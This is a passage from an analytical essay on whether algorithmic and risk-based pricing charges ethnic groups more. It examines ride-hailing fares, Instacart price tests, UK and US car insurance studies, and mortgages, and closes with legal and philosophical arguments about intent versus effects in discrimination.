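They repeated this for thresholds across the range and took a weighted average. For the share of non-white residents, the average was −0.32 for tracts where trips ended and −0.22 for tracts where they began. The minus sign means fares were lower where fewer non-white people lived. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Poverty had a similar effect, at −0.28 for trip destinations. Age had a larger one, at 0.69, with higher fares in neighbourhoods with younger residents. The share of residents without US citizenship made no significant difference.

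These numbers are in standard deviations, so a passenger can't tell from them how large the difference is in cents per mile. The weighting also comes from meta-analysis, which combines separate studies, but here every comparison uses the same tracts. The combined figure is therefore hard to interpret beyond its direction and rough size.

Pandey and Caliskan call the differences "AI bias", which they define as a difference in fares associated with the demographics of a neighbourhood. By that definition, such a difference counts as bias whatever caused it. They had no access to the companies' pricing systems, and the data contain no information about individual riders.

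Several ordinary causes could produce the same pattern:

- Trips may have been slower. Those that ended in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents took longer per mile, and the fare depends partly on time.
- Trips may have been shorter. Dividing a fare by its miles doesn't fully remove the effect of distance if the fare includes a fixed charge. With a charge of $2 plus $1 a mile, a two-mile trip costs $2.00 a mile and a ten-mile trip $1.20.
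- There may have been too few drivers. Neighbourhoods with more non-white residents had fewer trips, so high demand within them can't explain the fares. But a shortage of drivers would cause a surge even where few people want a ride.

A shortage of drivers might be related to ethnicity. Pandey and Caliskan cite an earlier experiment in Boston, where drivers cancelled on passengers with African-American names more than twice as often as on those with white-sounding names. Drivers may also avoid neighbourhoods because of crime, or go elsewhere for company bonuses. If such choices cause a shortage, the pricing system would raise fares without any information about who lives where. The city's data can't show whether this happens because they list only completed trips, not requests, and don't include drivers' locations.

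Taxi fares also include a fixed charge (one Chicago company charged $3.25 plus $2.25 a mile), and taxis drive through the same traffic, but their fares per mile had no significant association with the share of non-white residents. This makes it less likely that distance and traffic explain the whole price difference. However, the taxi data covered only 820 tracts, and people may take taxis for different kinds of trips.

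In a later study, *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) also used Chicago's data, but they asked whether ride-hailing costs more than a taxi and did not test the finding again. They trained a model on 81 million ride-hailing trips, mostly or entirely from 2023, to imitate the companies' pricing. They then used it to estimate what 5.8 million taxi trips would have cost with Uber or Lyft. The estimated fare was clearly below the taxi fare for about 15% of the trips and clearly above it for less than 1%.

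Liu and colleagues did not compare fares by the ethnicity of riders or neighbourhoods. Their finding about race is that Asian drivers reported the lowest hourly pay in a 2021 survey, with a median of $12 to $13. Their model would be poorly suited to detecting a small ethnic gap, since its typical error was $5.35 a trip.

### Personalised pricing in 2025 and 2026

All of these prices depended on place, or on place and time. Personalised pricing uses data about the individual customer, such as past purchases or behaviour on a website. The recent American investigations did not produce a reliable figure for how common it is.

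In July 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, ordered eight companies that sell pricing tools or advice to hand over information. In January 2025, FTC staff summarised documents from six of them, including Mastercard and the consultancy McKinsey, in *FTC Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study*. The six had at least 250 clients, among them grocers, clothes shops and car rental companies. That figure is not a count of companies that personalise prices, because some tools set one price for a whole group of stores, some only decide which products appear first, and some clients sell only to other businesses. Several of the six companies disputed that their tools set individual prices.

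The staff used invented examples to illustrate what the tools could do, and a few involve traits linked to ethnicity. A bank might offer different credit cards or money transfers to a visitor whose browser is set to Spanish. A cosmetics company might ask customers about their skin tone and use the answers to target promotions. Another example, an office supplies retailer that adjusts its website to the prices of nearby competitors, closely resembles the Staples case. But the summaries contain no measurements of what different ethnic groups paid.

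Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson, joined by fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak, objected that the agency's outgoing majority had rushed out the summaries after only a couple of months of receiving documents (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). The Trump administration then shelved the investigation, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025).

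That report, by a progressive think tank working with Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union, describes the only recent test discussed here that checked actual prices for an ethnic pattern. The test examined Instacart, an American service for ordering groceries from local shops. In September 2025, 437 volunteers put the same 18 to 20 products from the same store into their baskets at the same time and sent in screenshots. The researchers could use the submissions of 193 people, across five stores.

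Seventy-four percent of the products had more than one price. A dozen eggs at a Safeway in Washington, D.C., had five, from $3.99 to $4.79. The total for an identical basket varied by about 7% on average. In Seattle, for example, some people saw $114.34 and others $123.93.

The researchers then compared average prices by race, age, gender and income, and found only small differences, none of them statistically meaningful. They got the same result from regressions that took several characteristics into account at once. These regressions left out the Safeway shoppers because nobody had asked them about their shopping history. Instacart said it assigned customers to price groups at random and used no personal or demographic data in these tests. It added that brands advertising on its platform might use behavioural data for discounts.

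The result fits Instacart's explanation, but it is weak evidence that no ethnic gap existed. The volunteers were few and not representative of the US population. Suppose 30 of the 193 belonged to a minority, and basket totals had a standard deviation of 3%. The standard error of the difference between the groups would then be about 0.6 percentage points, and the study would miss a real gap of 1% more often than not.

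More importantly, everyone in a test shopped at the same store, so this design can't detect differences between places. In the example of the two areas, the whole disadvantage came from those differences.

Random price tests may treat every group alike and still lead to unequal prices later. Instacart's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company's algorithms helped to identify the product categories in which its customers were more price-sensitive, and to set prices accordingly. If a retailer learns from a test that shoppers at one store will pay higher prices, it can raise prices there permanently. The effect on an ethnic group then depends on who shops at that store. Groundwork Collaborative did not study whether price tests led to such increases.

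The think tank also estimated that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. That estimate assumes the family always gets the expensive basket. If Instacart reassigned customers to new groups each time, the family would sometimes get the cheap one, and much of the difference would cancel out.

Instacart ended the tests on 22 December 2025, according to Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). The month before, 88 volunteers in a smaller check had also found signs of similar tests at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

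In August 2026 the FTC proposed to warn companies that they might break the law if they use personal data to set prices without disclosing it, according to *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of 'personalized pricing'* (Hong, 2026). On 28 October the FTC (2026) announced a new inquiry, this time into companies that deal with consumers directly. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) names the nine: Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. The FTC's order requires them to document the inputs, tools and procedures they use to set prices and, in some cases, workers' pay. It is not a finding that any of them broke the law.

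The agency wants to know whether prices for the same product vary with personal data or other factors, such as membership of a loyalty programme. This differs from asking whether prices vary between ethnic groups, but a list of inputs would at least show whether the companies use likely proxies for ethnicity, such as location or language. Each company must reply within 45 days of receiving its order, so the first answers are due in mid-December 2026.

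## Prices set by expected risk: car insurance and credit

Some drivers will cost a car insurer far more than others, which gives it a reason to vary its prices that a shop usually lacks. The insurer predicts how much each driver will claim and charges more the higher the prediction. Lenders do much the same with the chance that a borrower will default. This is called risk-based pricing, and it makes an ethnic price gap harder to interpret. The raw disparity is the difference between what two groups pay on average. The adjusted disparity is what remains after researchers control for risk and other factors, so it depends on how they measure risk.

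### Citizens Advice and the "ethnicity penalty"

In March 2022 the British charity Citizens Advice reported that people of colour were paying more for car insurance. Its data came from budgets filled in by about 18,000 people who came to it for help with debt in 2021. Clients of colour paid £250 a year more on average than white clients, and the gap persisted when the charity controlled for gender, age and income.

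Citizens Advice also commissioned 649 test quotes for six invented customers at eight postcodes, keeping details such as the car, the job and the lack of past claims mostly the same. Quotes were at least £280 higher in postcodes where more than half of the residents were people of colour. The charity said that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not explain the difference. But eight postcodes are too few to separate the effects of these four factors from each other or from the effect of ethnicity.

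White residents of those postcodes got the same high quotes. The charity estimated that 26% of people of colour in England lived in such areas, compared with 2% of white people. If everyone there paid £280 more and nobody elsewhere did, people of colour would pay about £67 more than white people on average (24% of £280). So the postcode effect alone can't explain the £250 gap among the charity's clients.

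In *Discriminatory Pricing*, Hann, Lynn and colleagues (2023) repeated the client analysis for Citizens Advice with about 15,000 people who had sought help in 2022. After controlling for age, gender and income, they estimated average costs of £864 for people of colour and £616 for white people. The gap was largest for Black clients, at £297. A third analysis in 2024, which used 20,495 clients and also controlled for disability, estimated the overall gap at £307.

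None of the three client analyses had data on claims or controlled for where people lived. The clients also weren't typical drivers, since those in the 2023 report had an average income of just under £18,000. The figures of £250 to £307 are therefore close to raw disparities. They are good evidence that clients of colour paid more, but they can't show whether insurers charged them more for the same risk.

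The Association of British Insurers replied that insurers never use ethnicity when setting prices, according to The Independent's *Motorists paying 'ethnicity penalty' for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*. That reply addresses direct discrimination, but Hann and colleagues argued that the gap might be indirect discrimination, in which case insurers would have to justify their pricing.

### The regulator's analysis of 6.1 million policies

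The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, could obtain the risk data that the charity lacked. In December 2025 it published *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, which used records from insurers with 57% of the market, covering 2019 to early 2024. The researchers removed unsuitable records, such as cancelled policies and policies without a usable forecast of claims, which left 6.1 million of the original 12.6 million.

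Premiums were much higher in areas with more ethnic minority residents, but so were the claims that insurers expected. To separate the two, the team used a regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes to the premium while holding the others constant. With the coefficients from *Annexes for Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity*, its main part is:

log(premium) = constant + 0.832 × log(expected claims) + 0.178 × minority share + other factors

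Expected claims are the insurer's own forecast for the policy. The minority share is the proportion of local residents from ethnic minority backgrounds, from 0 to 1. The other factors are the driver's age group, whether the area is urban, how long the policy has run, whether it renews automatically, and the insurer and type of policy. The model also includes an adjustment for each area to capture local differences missing from the data. Altogether, it accounts for about 83% of the variation in the logarithm of the premium.

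Because the premium is in logarithms, the coefficients translate into percentage changes. If expected claims double, the premium rises by about 78%. If the minority share goes from 0 to 1, the premium rises by about 19%, all else equal.

Real areas differ by less than that. In Luton, where 43% of residents are from ethnic minority backgrounds, the average premium was £627. The raw difference was almost £300, but the adjusted difference was £28, so the modelled premium for a similar but entirely white area was £599. The adjusted difference was £24 in West London, £13 in Bradford and £4 in Ipswich.

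The coefficient and these amounts don't quite agree. Luton's minority share is 43%, so a coefficient of 0.178 implies premiums about 8% higher, which is £46 rather than £28. For Ipswich, both methods give £4. Barakov and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, which may come from converting logarithms back into pounds. Even £46 is a small part of £300.

### Areas instead of people

British insurers don't record ethnicity, so the FCA's researchers matched each policy's postcode with the census. The census areas have only 1,000 to 3,000 residents, but comparing areas could still miss a price gap between neighbours.

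The £28 in Luton is an average for everyone who lives there, including white drivers, so it does not measure the gap between two ethnic groups. If the average driver from an ethnic minority lives in an area with a 45% minority share, and the average white driver in one with 12%, the coefficient implies a gap of about 6%, or roughly £25 on the average premium of £436.

The researchers combined Asian, Black, mixed and other groups into one because many areas had too few members of each. They report that analysing the groups separately did not change their conclusions. Areas with many ethnic minority residents were also under-represented in the sample. Judging by where policyholders lived, about 12.4% belonged to an ethnic minority, compared with 18.3% of the population. People from ethnic minorities may be less likely to own cars, or the sample may have left out the insurers they use.

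### Using the insurers' own forecasts

The study's most serious weakness is that its main control, the forecasts of claims, comes from the insurers whose prices it examines. If a forecast is biased, the regression treats the bias as risk.

Suppose drivers in two areas will cost an insurer £300 each on average. The insurer's model correctly predicts £300 in the first area but predicts £360 in the second, where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. If the premium is £400 in the first area, the regression's coefficient on expected claims implies about £466 in the second. The regression therefore attributes the whole £66 difference to higher expected claims and shows no adjusted gap. It can detect an extra charge added after the forecast, but not an error in the forecast.

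Barakov and colleagues therefore compared the forecasts with what insurers paid out. The forecasts exceeded the payouts by roughly the same amount in most areas, whatever their ethnic make-up. As a percentage of the forecast, the excess was smaller where the minority share was higher. This is some evidence against the scenario in the example. However, the excess in pounds was somewhat larger in the tenth of areas with the highest minority shares. The researchers attribute this mainly to a few extreme values, but these areas matter most here because about half or more of their residents belong to ethnic minorities.

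Missing data weaken the check further. The payout was either missing or zero for 53% of policies. A zero could mean that the driver made no claim, the claim was still open or the insurer had not reported it, and the researchers often couldn't tell which. They wanted to rerun the regression with actual payouts instead of forecasts, but concluded that the data were not good enough. If unreported claims were more common in some areas than in others, the comparison of averages would be wrong too.

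They also repeated the comparison without the zeros. Payouts then rose faster than forecasts as the minority share increased, which seems to suggest that insurers were undercharging those areas. But removing zeros also removes the drivers who really had no claims, so the comparison reflects only the size of claims, not how often they happen. If 10% of drivers in one area claim £2,000 each and 5% in another claim £3,000 each, the first area costs more per driver (£200 compared with £150), but the second looks more expensive without the zeros.

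### What might explain the rest

Reynolds, the FCA's interim director of insurance, wrote in *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity* that "we don't – and probably can't – know" why the remaining difference occurs. He suggested that it may arise because some insurers leave motoring convictions out of their forecasts and add them later, or spread their fixed costs unevenly.

Insurers may also charge more where they are less certain of the risk, which would be a version of the problem with thin records. An insurer with few customers in an area knows less about the risk there and may add a margin to its prices. If many of the area's residents belong to ethnic minorities, those residents would pay more even if their claims were no higher.

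Reynolds concluded that lower prices in these areas would have to come from lower claims costs. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Citizens Advice on consumer finance follow-up, dated 6 July 2026* (2026), Citizens Advice wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee that it accepted that risk largely explained the price differences, but was disappointed that no action followed to help people with high premiums. The charity had proposed vouchers for low-income households.

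### Illinois: one driver in 923 ZIP codes

American researchers have tried to measure risk without relying on each insurer's forecasts. In April 2017, ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas*, a joint investigation with Consumer Reports, compared premiums with the claims insurers had paid in each ZIP code. The journalists asked every state for these figures, but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied them.

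ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* compares the average loss in each ZIP code with each company's quote for one invented driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry. The journalists calculated the average loss by dividing the amount that all insurers together had paid for liability claims (injury and damage to others) by the number of insured cars.

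In Illinois, 33 of the 34 insurers quoted the same woman at least 10% more, on average, in ZIP codes with mostly minority residents than in white ones with similar losses. For example, insurers paid out $172 a year per car in a ZIP code in East Garfield Park, a poor and mostly minority part of Chicago, and $216 in a ZIP code in Lake View, which is richer and whiter. Yet Geico Casualty quoted her $409 in the first and $338 in the second.

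This Chicago example is not typical of the state. In Chicago alone, the journalists found gaps above 10% at only eight companies, and several had almost no gap. An Illinois law requires each insurer to charge the same price for injury cover throughout the city, so only the price of property damage cover can vary there.

The insurance industry objected to comparing premiums with average losses. Lynch (2017), the chief actuary of an industry institute, pointed out in *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* that the average loss covers all drivers in a ZIP code, while the premium is for one driver. Lynch gave an example in which drivers cost $200 to insure if they drive 10,000 miles a year and $100 if they drive 5,000. Everyone in one ZIP code drives the longer distance, and everyone in another, mostly minority ZIP code drives the shorter one. A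 fair insurer would quote a long-distance driver $200 in both, but relative to the average loss, that quote would look twice as high in the minority ZIP code.

The objection is sound in principle, but Lynch gave no figures showing that drivers in minority ZIP codes drive less. The mismatch could also have the opposite effect. If those drivers have more accidents than the teacher for reasons unrelated to the neighbourhood, the average loss overstates her risk there, and the true gap is larger than ProPublica reported.

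Lynch also points out, perhaps more importantly, that drivers can buy different amounts of cover and that an insurer pays less on a policy with a low limit. If people in poorer minority neighbourhoods tend to buy less cover, their average losses will be low even if their accidents are just as costly. The invented teacher always bought the same cover. California's figures adjust for this by counting only the minimum level of cover. Only 8 of 21 companies there had gaps above 10% in risky areas. That fits Lynch's explanation, but California also regulates insurers much more strictly than Illinois does.

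ProPublica could check one insurer's gap against the company's own losses, using a document that Nationwide had filed in California. The gap for Nationwide's subsidiary Allied rose from 14% to 21% when the journalists used the company's losses instead of the state's averages, so the averages had not created the gap in this case.

*Rating Automobile Insurance* (Lynch, 2021) later presented figures from an insurers' association that appear to be loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay back in claims. If insurers overcharged minority neighbourhoods, the ratio there should be lower. In Chicago it was 55.0% in minority neighbourhoods and 53.8% in others; in the rest of Illinois it was 57.2% and 58.5% respectively. Loss ratios compare the premiums and claims of the same drivers, so they avoid the mismatch Lynch had criticised. But they are averages over all drivers and companies, so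 careful drivers can be overcharged without lowering the ratio if others in the neighbourhood pay too little.

### The Illinois data in 2026

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, returned to ProPublica's Illinois quotes, mainly to show that auditors of pricing systems often calculate statistical uncertainty wrongly. Of the 923 ZIP codes in their data, 104 were at least half non-white. The average quote was $482 in these and $356 in the others, a raw gap of 35%, although average losses were only 12% higher.

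They then ran a separate regression for each company, controlling for the average loss and for whether the ZIP code was in Chicago. All 34 insurers charged more in the minority ZIP codes, by 9% to 43%, or $34 to $158 a year at the average premium.

The analysis is new, but it uses prices from 2017 and losses from 2012 to 2014, so it can't show what these companies charge today. Huang and Hooker present it to illustrate their method and draw no conclusions about discriminatory intent. Lynch's objection also applies to their results, which are based on the same driver and losses.

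Their model is also much coarser than the FCA's. On average it accounts for 44% of the variation in a company's quotes. It treats all places outside Chicago alike, from dense suburbs to farming towns. The minority ZIP codes outside the city are probably more urban than the white ones, so some of the remaining gap may reflect differences in traffic or theft that a three-year average of liability claims doesn't capture.

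### Washington, D.C.: a gap without postcodes

The insurance regulator in Washington, D.C. (DISB) went further than either study by estimating the race of individual policyholders. Its *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* used data from insurers on policies from 2019 to 2021 that covered one driver and one car. It inferred race statistically from names and addresses, so it will have misclassified some people.

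Black drivers paid an average of $1,031 a year and white drivers $705, a raw gap of $326. The gap was still $271 after controls for age, gender, driving record, claims history, type of policy and other factors. Washington has long prohibited insurers from setting prices by neighbourhood, so postcode pricing can't be the cause. DISB mentions credit scores and homeowner discounts as possible explanations because both are correlated with race, but had not collected data on them.

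The same report shows that insurers' losses on Black drivers were 2.38 times those on white drivers, while premiums were only 1.46 times as high. Black drivers therefore received about 1.6 times as much in claims per dollar of premium. They paid too little judged by loss ratios, even though they paid $271 too much judged by the factors DISB controlled for.

DISB does not accept that Black drivers are more dangerous, and it wants to find out whether roads or other local conditions contribute to their claims. NAMIC, a trade association of insurers, responded that the study did not support the idea of unfair discrimination. Both positions are compatible with the numbers, because the cause of higher claims costs cannot be determined from the costs alone.

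### Why the British and American results differ

| Data | Ethnicity | Control for risk | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt clients in Britain, 2021–2022 | Individual | None | £250 | £249 (age, gender and income only) |
| Policies in England and Wales, 2019–2024 | Share of area's residents | Insurer's forecast for each policy | Almost £300 in Luton | £28 in Luton |
| Quotes in Illinois, 2017 | ZIP code at least half non-white | All insurers' past claims in the ZIP code | $126 | $34 to $158, by company |
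| Policies in Washington, D.C., 2019–2021 | Individual, inferred | Driving record, claims history and other factors | $326 | $271 |

The British and Illinois studies both compare areas, but the FCA concluded that risk explained nearly all of the price difference, while Huang and Hooker found a gap at every company. The main reason is probably that they controlled for risk differently. The FCA used insurers' own forecasts, which include almost everything a company knows about the driver, the car and the street, so they predict premiums very well whether or not the forecasts are fair. Huang and Hooker used the average loss in each ZIP code. This comes from claims that insurers actually paid, so a biased forecast can't distort it in the same way, but it is a crude measure of what an individual driver will cost.

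The studies also disagree less than the gap between £28 and $158 suggests. The Luton figures compare an area with a 43% minority share to an entirely white one, whereas the Illinois study compares areas on either side of 50%. Suppose a typical minority ZIP code is 70% non-white and a typical white one 13%. The price gap would then be about 11% using the FCA's coefficient of 0.178, or about 6% using the lower rate implied by the Luton figures. The smallest gaps in Illinois, at 9% to 10%, are in this range, but the largest, at 43%, are far above it.

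Regulation, competition and the year may account for some of the remaining gap. A more informative test would replace the forecasts with sufficiently complete records of actual claims for each policy and include each driver's ethnicity. The FCA had neither kind of data. So far, the British evidence supports only the conclusion that most of the raw gap is associated with higher expected claims and that a difference of a few per cent remains unexplained.

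### Mortgages

In part of the American mortgage market, interest rates can be compared without measuring each borrower's risk directly. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies under government control, buy many loans from lenders and take over the risk of default. In return they charge a fee that depends largely on the borrower's credit score and on the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. If two borrowers fall into the same band on both measures, a difference in their interest rates can hardly reflect credit risk, because the lender no longer bears it.

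In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than other borrowers with equivalent risk. They estimated the extra cost at more than $450 million a year, including federally insured loans. On loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gaps were similar at online lenders that rely on algorithms and at traditional lenders. The loans date from 2019 or earlier.

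The interest rate is only part of what a mortgage costs, however. American borrowers can pay an upfront fee, called discount points, to get a lower rate. In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, Bhutta and Hizmo (2021) also found that minority borrowers paid higher rates on federally insured loans, but differences in discount points offset the gap. A disparity in one part of a price can therefore shrink or disappear in the total.

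In Britain, FCA staff published an analysis of mortgage prices by demographic characteristics in 2025. But Barakov and colleagues say the regulator had not analysed price outcomes by ethnicity before their work on car insurance.

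## Intention, and whether it is a good test for automated decisions

Price data can't show what anyone at an insurer or a shop intended, and intention doesn't matter under the European definition of indirect discrimination. People disagree about whether this is fair, and the disagreement is hard to follow because they use "intention" to mean at least four different things.

### Four things called intention

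The shop with two areas charged €12 in area A, where most of its Roma visitors live, and €10 in area B. Its manager could have arrived at these prices in several ways:

- The manager dislikes Roma and raises the price in area A to make them pay more. This is wanting to harm the group.
- The manager has nothing against Roma but expects them to accept higher prices, and so charges more where many of them live. This is using the characteristic as a reason.
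- The manager cares only about profit, but an analyst warned before the launch that Roma would see prices 13% higher on average. This is knowing that harm will follow.
- The manager had no idea until a customer complained a year later, and then left the prices alone. This is keeping a practice after learning of the harm.

It is also possible that nobody at the shop ever finds out. That is perhaps the likeliest case, since the shop doesn't record ethnicity.

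A decision-maker can use a characteristic as a reason without being hostile to the people who have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives the example of a restaurant owner who refuses to hire people of a certain race because racist customers would stay away. The owner wants profit, but race is still the reason for the refusal. The University of Oxford's *What is Indirect Discrimination?* describes a 2009 case in which the US Supreme Court took a similar view. The city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' test for fear of indirect discrimination. The court held by five votes to four that the city had discriminated against the white firefighters who had done well, whatever its motives.

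Some philosophers define intentional discrimination more narrowly. In *Intentional and Unintentional Discrimination*, Dinur argues that it requires a discriminatory belief, such as that members of a group are inferior, which the person treats as a reason for the action. It is unclear whether the manager who expects Roma to accept higher prices has such a belief, because Dinur deliberately leaves open which generalisations about groups are objectionable.

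None of these distinctions matches the one between direct and indirect discrimination. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, somebody with an unconscious bias can discriminate directly without intending to. Conversely, an employer who wants to get rid of women could dismiss everyone shorter than 5 feet 10 inches, which is a neutral rule with a hostile purpose. (A court may treat such a hidden purpose as direct discrimination.)

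### "Because of" and "in spite of"

In a case about government jobs in Massachusetts, the US Supreme Court had to decide which of these states of mind matter. State law ranked veterans who qualified for a post ahead of all non-veterans, and veterans kept this priority for life. Feeney, who was not a veteran, had worked for the state for twelve years and passed several exams for better jobs, but each time she ranked below male veterans with lower scores, according to the summary of *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Fewer than 2% of the state's veterans were women, according to the encyclopedia article of the same name.

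Title VII exempts laws that favour veterans, so Feeney could not rely on the effects test from *Griggs*. *Intent & Equal Protection* (1983) gives this as the reason she sued under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause instead. The Supreme Court had already held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a neutral law does not violate that clause merely because it affects one race more than another. The claimant must trace the effect to a discriminatory purpose.

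A lower court nevertheless decided in Feeney's favour. It accepted that the state had not set out to exclude women, but found the consequences too inevitable to have been "unintended". The Supreme Court reversed this by seven votes to two. It agreed that calling the harm to women unforeseeable would be disingenuous. But it held that a discriminatory purpose implies more than "intent as awareness of consequences". The legislature must have "selected or reaffirmed" the law at least partly "because of" its adverse effects on women, and not merely "in spite of" them.

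The court saw no sign of this. The state had always defined veterans without regard to sex and had included women who served. Many non-veterans were men, and they lost out too.

The clause binds public authorities, not private companies, but if the same test applied to the shop, the manager who dislikes Roma would fail it, and the one who uses their ethnicity as a reason probably would too. The manager who ignored the analyst's warning would pass. So would the one who left the prices unchanged after the complaint, because "reaffirmed" covers keeping a practice only if the harm is part of the reason for keeping it.

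An automated pricing system will nearly always pass a test of intent. It selects €12 because that price earns the most, never because it harms Roma. Massachusetts used a neutral criterion that correlated with sex largely because of federal military policy, which the state did not control. A company that prices by postcode is in much the same position, but it may not even know about the correlation.

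The decision had critics from the start. *Intent & Equal Protection* argued that it made the intent standard "virtually useless" as a test of race and sex discrimination. One can also read the decision as a limit on what judges should do. The court said the preference might be unwise, but it did not think the Constitution protects people from every unwise law.

### The argument for judging effects

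The case for a test of effects is usually a mixture of moral and practical claims. Set out in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who pays more loses the same amount whatever the motive.
2. A model has no motives, and many people share responsibility for what it does.
3. A system that maximises profit or accuracy finds proxies without anyone telling it to.
4. Motives are hard to prove.
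5. Effects are something that outsiders can measure and companies can correct.

If these claims are right, a test of intent will miss much of the harm that automated systems do, and more of it than a test of effects would. But each claim is open to objection, and two need to be weakened before they are defensible.

### Does motive change the wrong?

A Roma visitor in area A sees a price €2 higher than in area B whichever manager set it, so the first claim is plainly true of financial loss. It is less clearly true of other losses. A customer who learns that the shop raised the price out of dislike may feel humiliated as well as overcharged, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such distress as a possible further harm.

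Some acts also seem wrong even though the victim loses nothing. Dinur describes a warden in apartheid South Africa who gives Black prisoners shorts and white prisoners long trousers because she thinks shorts are humiliating. The shorts happen to be a material advantage. Dinur argues that somebody who acts on a discriminatory belief endorses it, and that this makes the act itself worse. She intends this claim to be separate from how much blame the person deserves.

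Benjamin Eidelson, another philosopher of discrimination, argues that disrespect is what makes discrimination wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, a person discriminates wrongfully by failing to give someone's interests the weight they deserve when deciding what to do.

One reply is that motives affect how we should judge people, not which acts are permissible. Rescuing a drowning swimmer in the hope of a reward is still permissible. T. M. Scanlon is the best-known defender of this view, but he makes an exception for discrimination, so his defence is of limited use here. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who explains the wrong of discrimination by its harm, can say that an employer whose sexist motive harms no one shows bad character but does nothing impermissible. Many people will find that hard to accept in the warden's case.

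Deborah Hellman considers discrimination wrong when it demeans people, regardless of motive or harm. Whether it demeans them depends on how others have treated their group in the past and on the power of the person who discriminates. This theory is difficult to apply to online prices, because a customer who sees only one price receives no message about Roma, at least until somebody publishes a comparison.

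It seems better to concede the objection. A price set out of malice is probably a worse wrong than an accidental one, but this doesn't make the accidental one acceptable. Dinur limits her argument to individuals acting in a private capacity and thinks precise legal conclusions would need further work. Eidelson's theory might even support some concern with effects, because he thinks respect includes making an effort to find out what people's interests are. A company that never checks how its prices affect minorities has made little such effort.

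The first claim therefore has to be narrower than it sounds. The financial loss is the same, which is a reason to give the person who suffers it some remedy, but not a reason to treat all the managers alike.

### When nobody in particular decided

An organisation that uses an AI system rarely makes all the important choices about it. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes in his Council of Europe study that many of these choices come before the system is in use, and that their effects may appear only afterwards. For example, a car insurer might buy a risk score for each neighbourhood from one company and the pricing software from another. An analyst chooses the target variable, and a manager approves the result. Quite possibly, none of these people has seen premiums broken down by ethnicity. A court looking for discriminatory intention would then find none, even though one ethnic group pays more.

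But the concept of intention can still make sense for organisations. Legislatures consist of many people too, and in *Feeney* the Supreme Court was willing to look for a purpose in everything the legislature had done to create and extend the preference. Courts also regularly attribute knowledge and purposes to companies. As Zuiderveen Borgesius points out, when an automated system makes decisions, an organisation has decided to use it for that task. Because the model itself has no motive, courts applying an intent test will often find no intent, but someone may still be responsible.

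Language models also slightly complicate the claim about machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination by whether the disadvantage results from representing the victim as having the trait. A calculator that multiplies a base price by a postcode factor contains no such representation, but a language model that can infer an applicant's ethnicity from hobbies and volunteering may contain something like one, although this still isn't a wish to harm anybody.

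A compromise would be to make companies liable for harm that they knew about. This would cover the manager who ignored the warning and the one who did nothing after the complaint, but it would also give companies a reason not to look for harm. British car insurers don't record ethnicity, so under a test of actual knowledge they could set the same prices for decades without becoming liable. A judge could instead ask what a company ought to have known. That would be better, but the judge would then be examining the size of the effect and how easily the company could have found it, rather than the company's intention.

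### Inequality that the company did not cause

The earlier examples of proxies and profitable prices largely support the third claim, but it is hard to decide what to conclude from this. A system may reproduce a difference between groups because the difference really exists, and the company using the system may have played no part in creating it.

This is a serious objection. An insurer may face higher claims in one area because the roads there are dangerous, but it didn't build those roads. If people from a minority earn less because employers discriminate against them, a lender that looks at income is responding to the effects of other people's discrimination. The lender might reasonably ask why it should bear the cost.

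Hellman (2017) argues in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* that a neutral practice sometimes wrongs people because it compounds an earlier injustice against them. The argument is based on a 1969 American case about a paper company whose seniority system effectively kept Black workers out of its better-paid jobs. A federal appeals court prohibited the system, reasoning that an employer who adopts a system that "necessarily carries forward the incidents of discrimination into the present" is still discriminating. The court made an exception for what safety and efficiency require.

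In a draft on big data, Hellman (2020) separates three things that past injustice might require of people today: helping to build more just institutions, compensating the victims, and taking care in how they treat the victims. Her principle concerns the third, so it does not make a company responsible for repairing society. A lender did not cause the low wages, but it can avoid using them as grounds for a further disadvantage.

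Hellman (2021), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, applies the principle to algorithms. Past injustice sometimes makes data inaccurate, as when police records overstate crime in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood. More accurate data would then help to avoid compounding the injustice. But accurate data can still record the result of an injustice, such as a low income, and better measurement won't help with that. In both cases, Hellman treats the risk of compounding injustice as a reason against a decision, but one that other reasons may outweigh.

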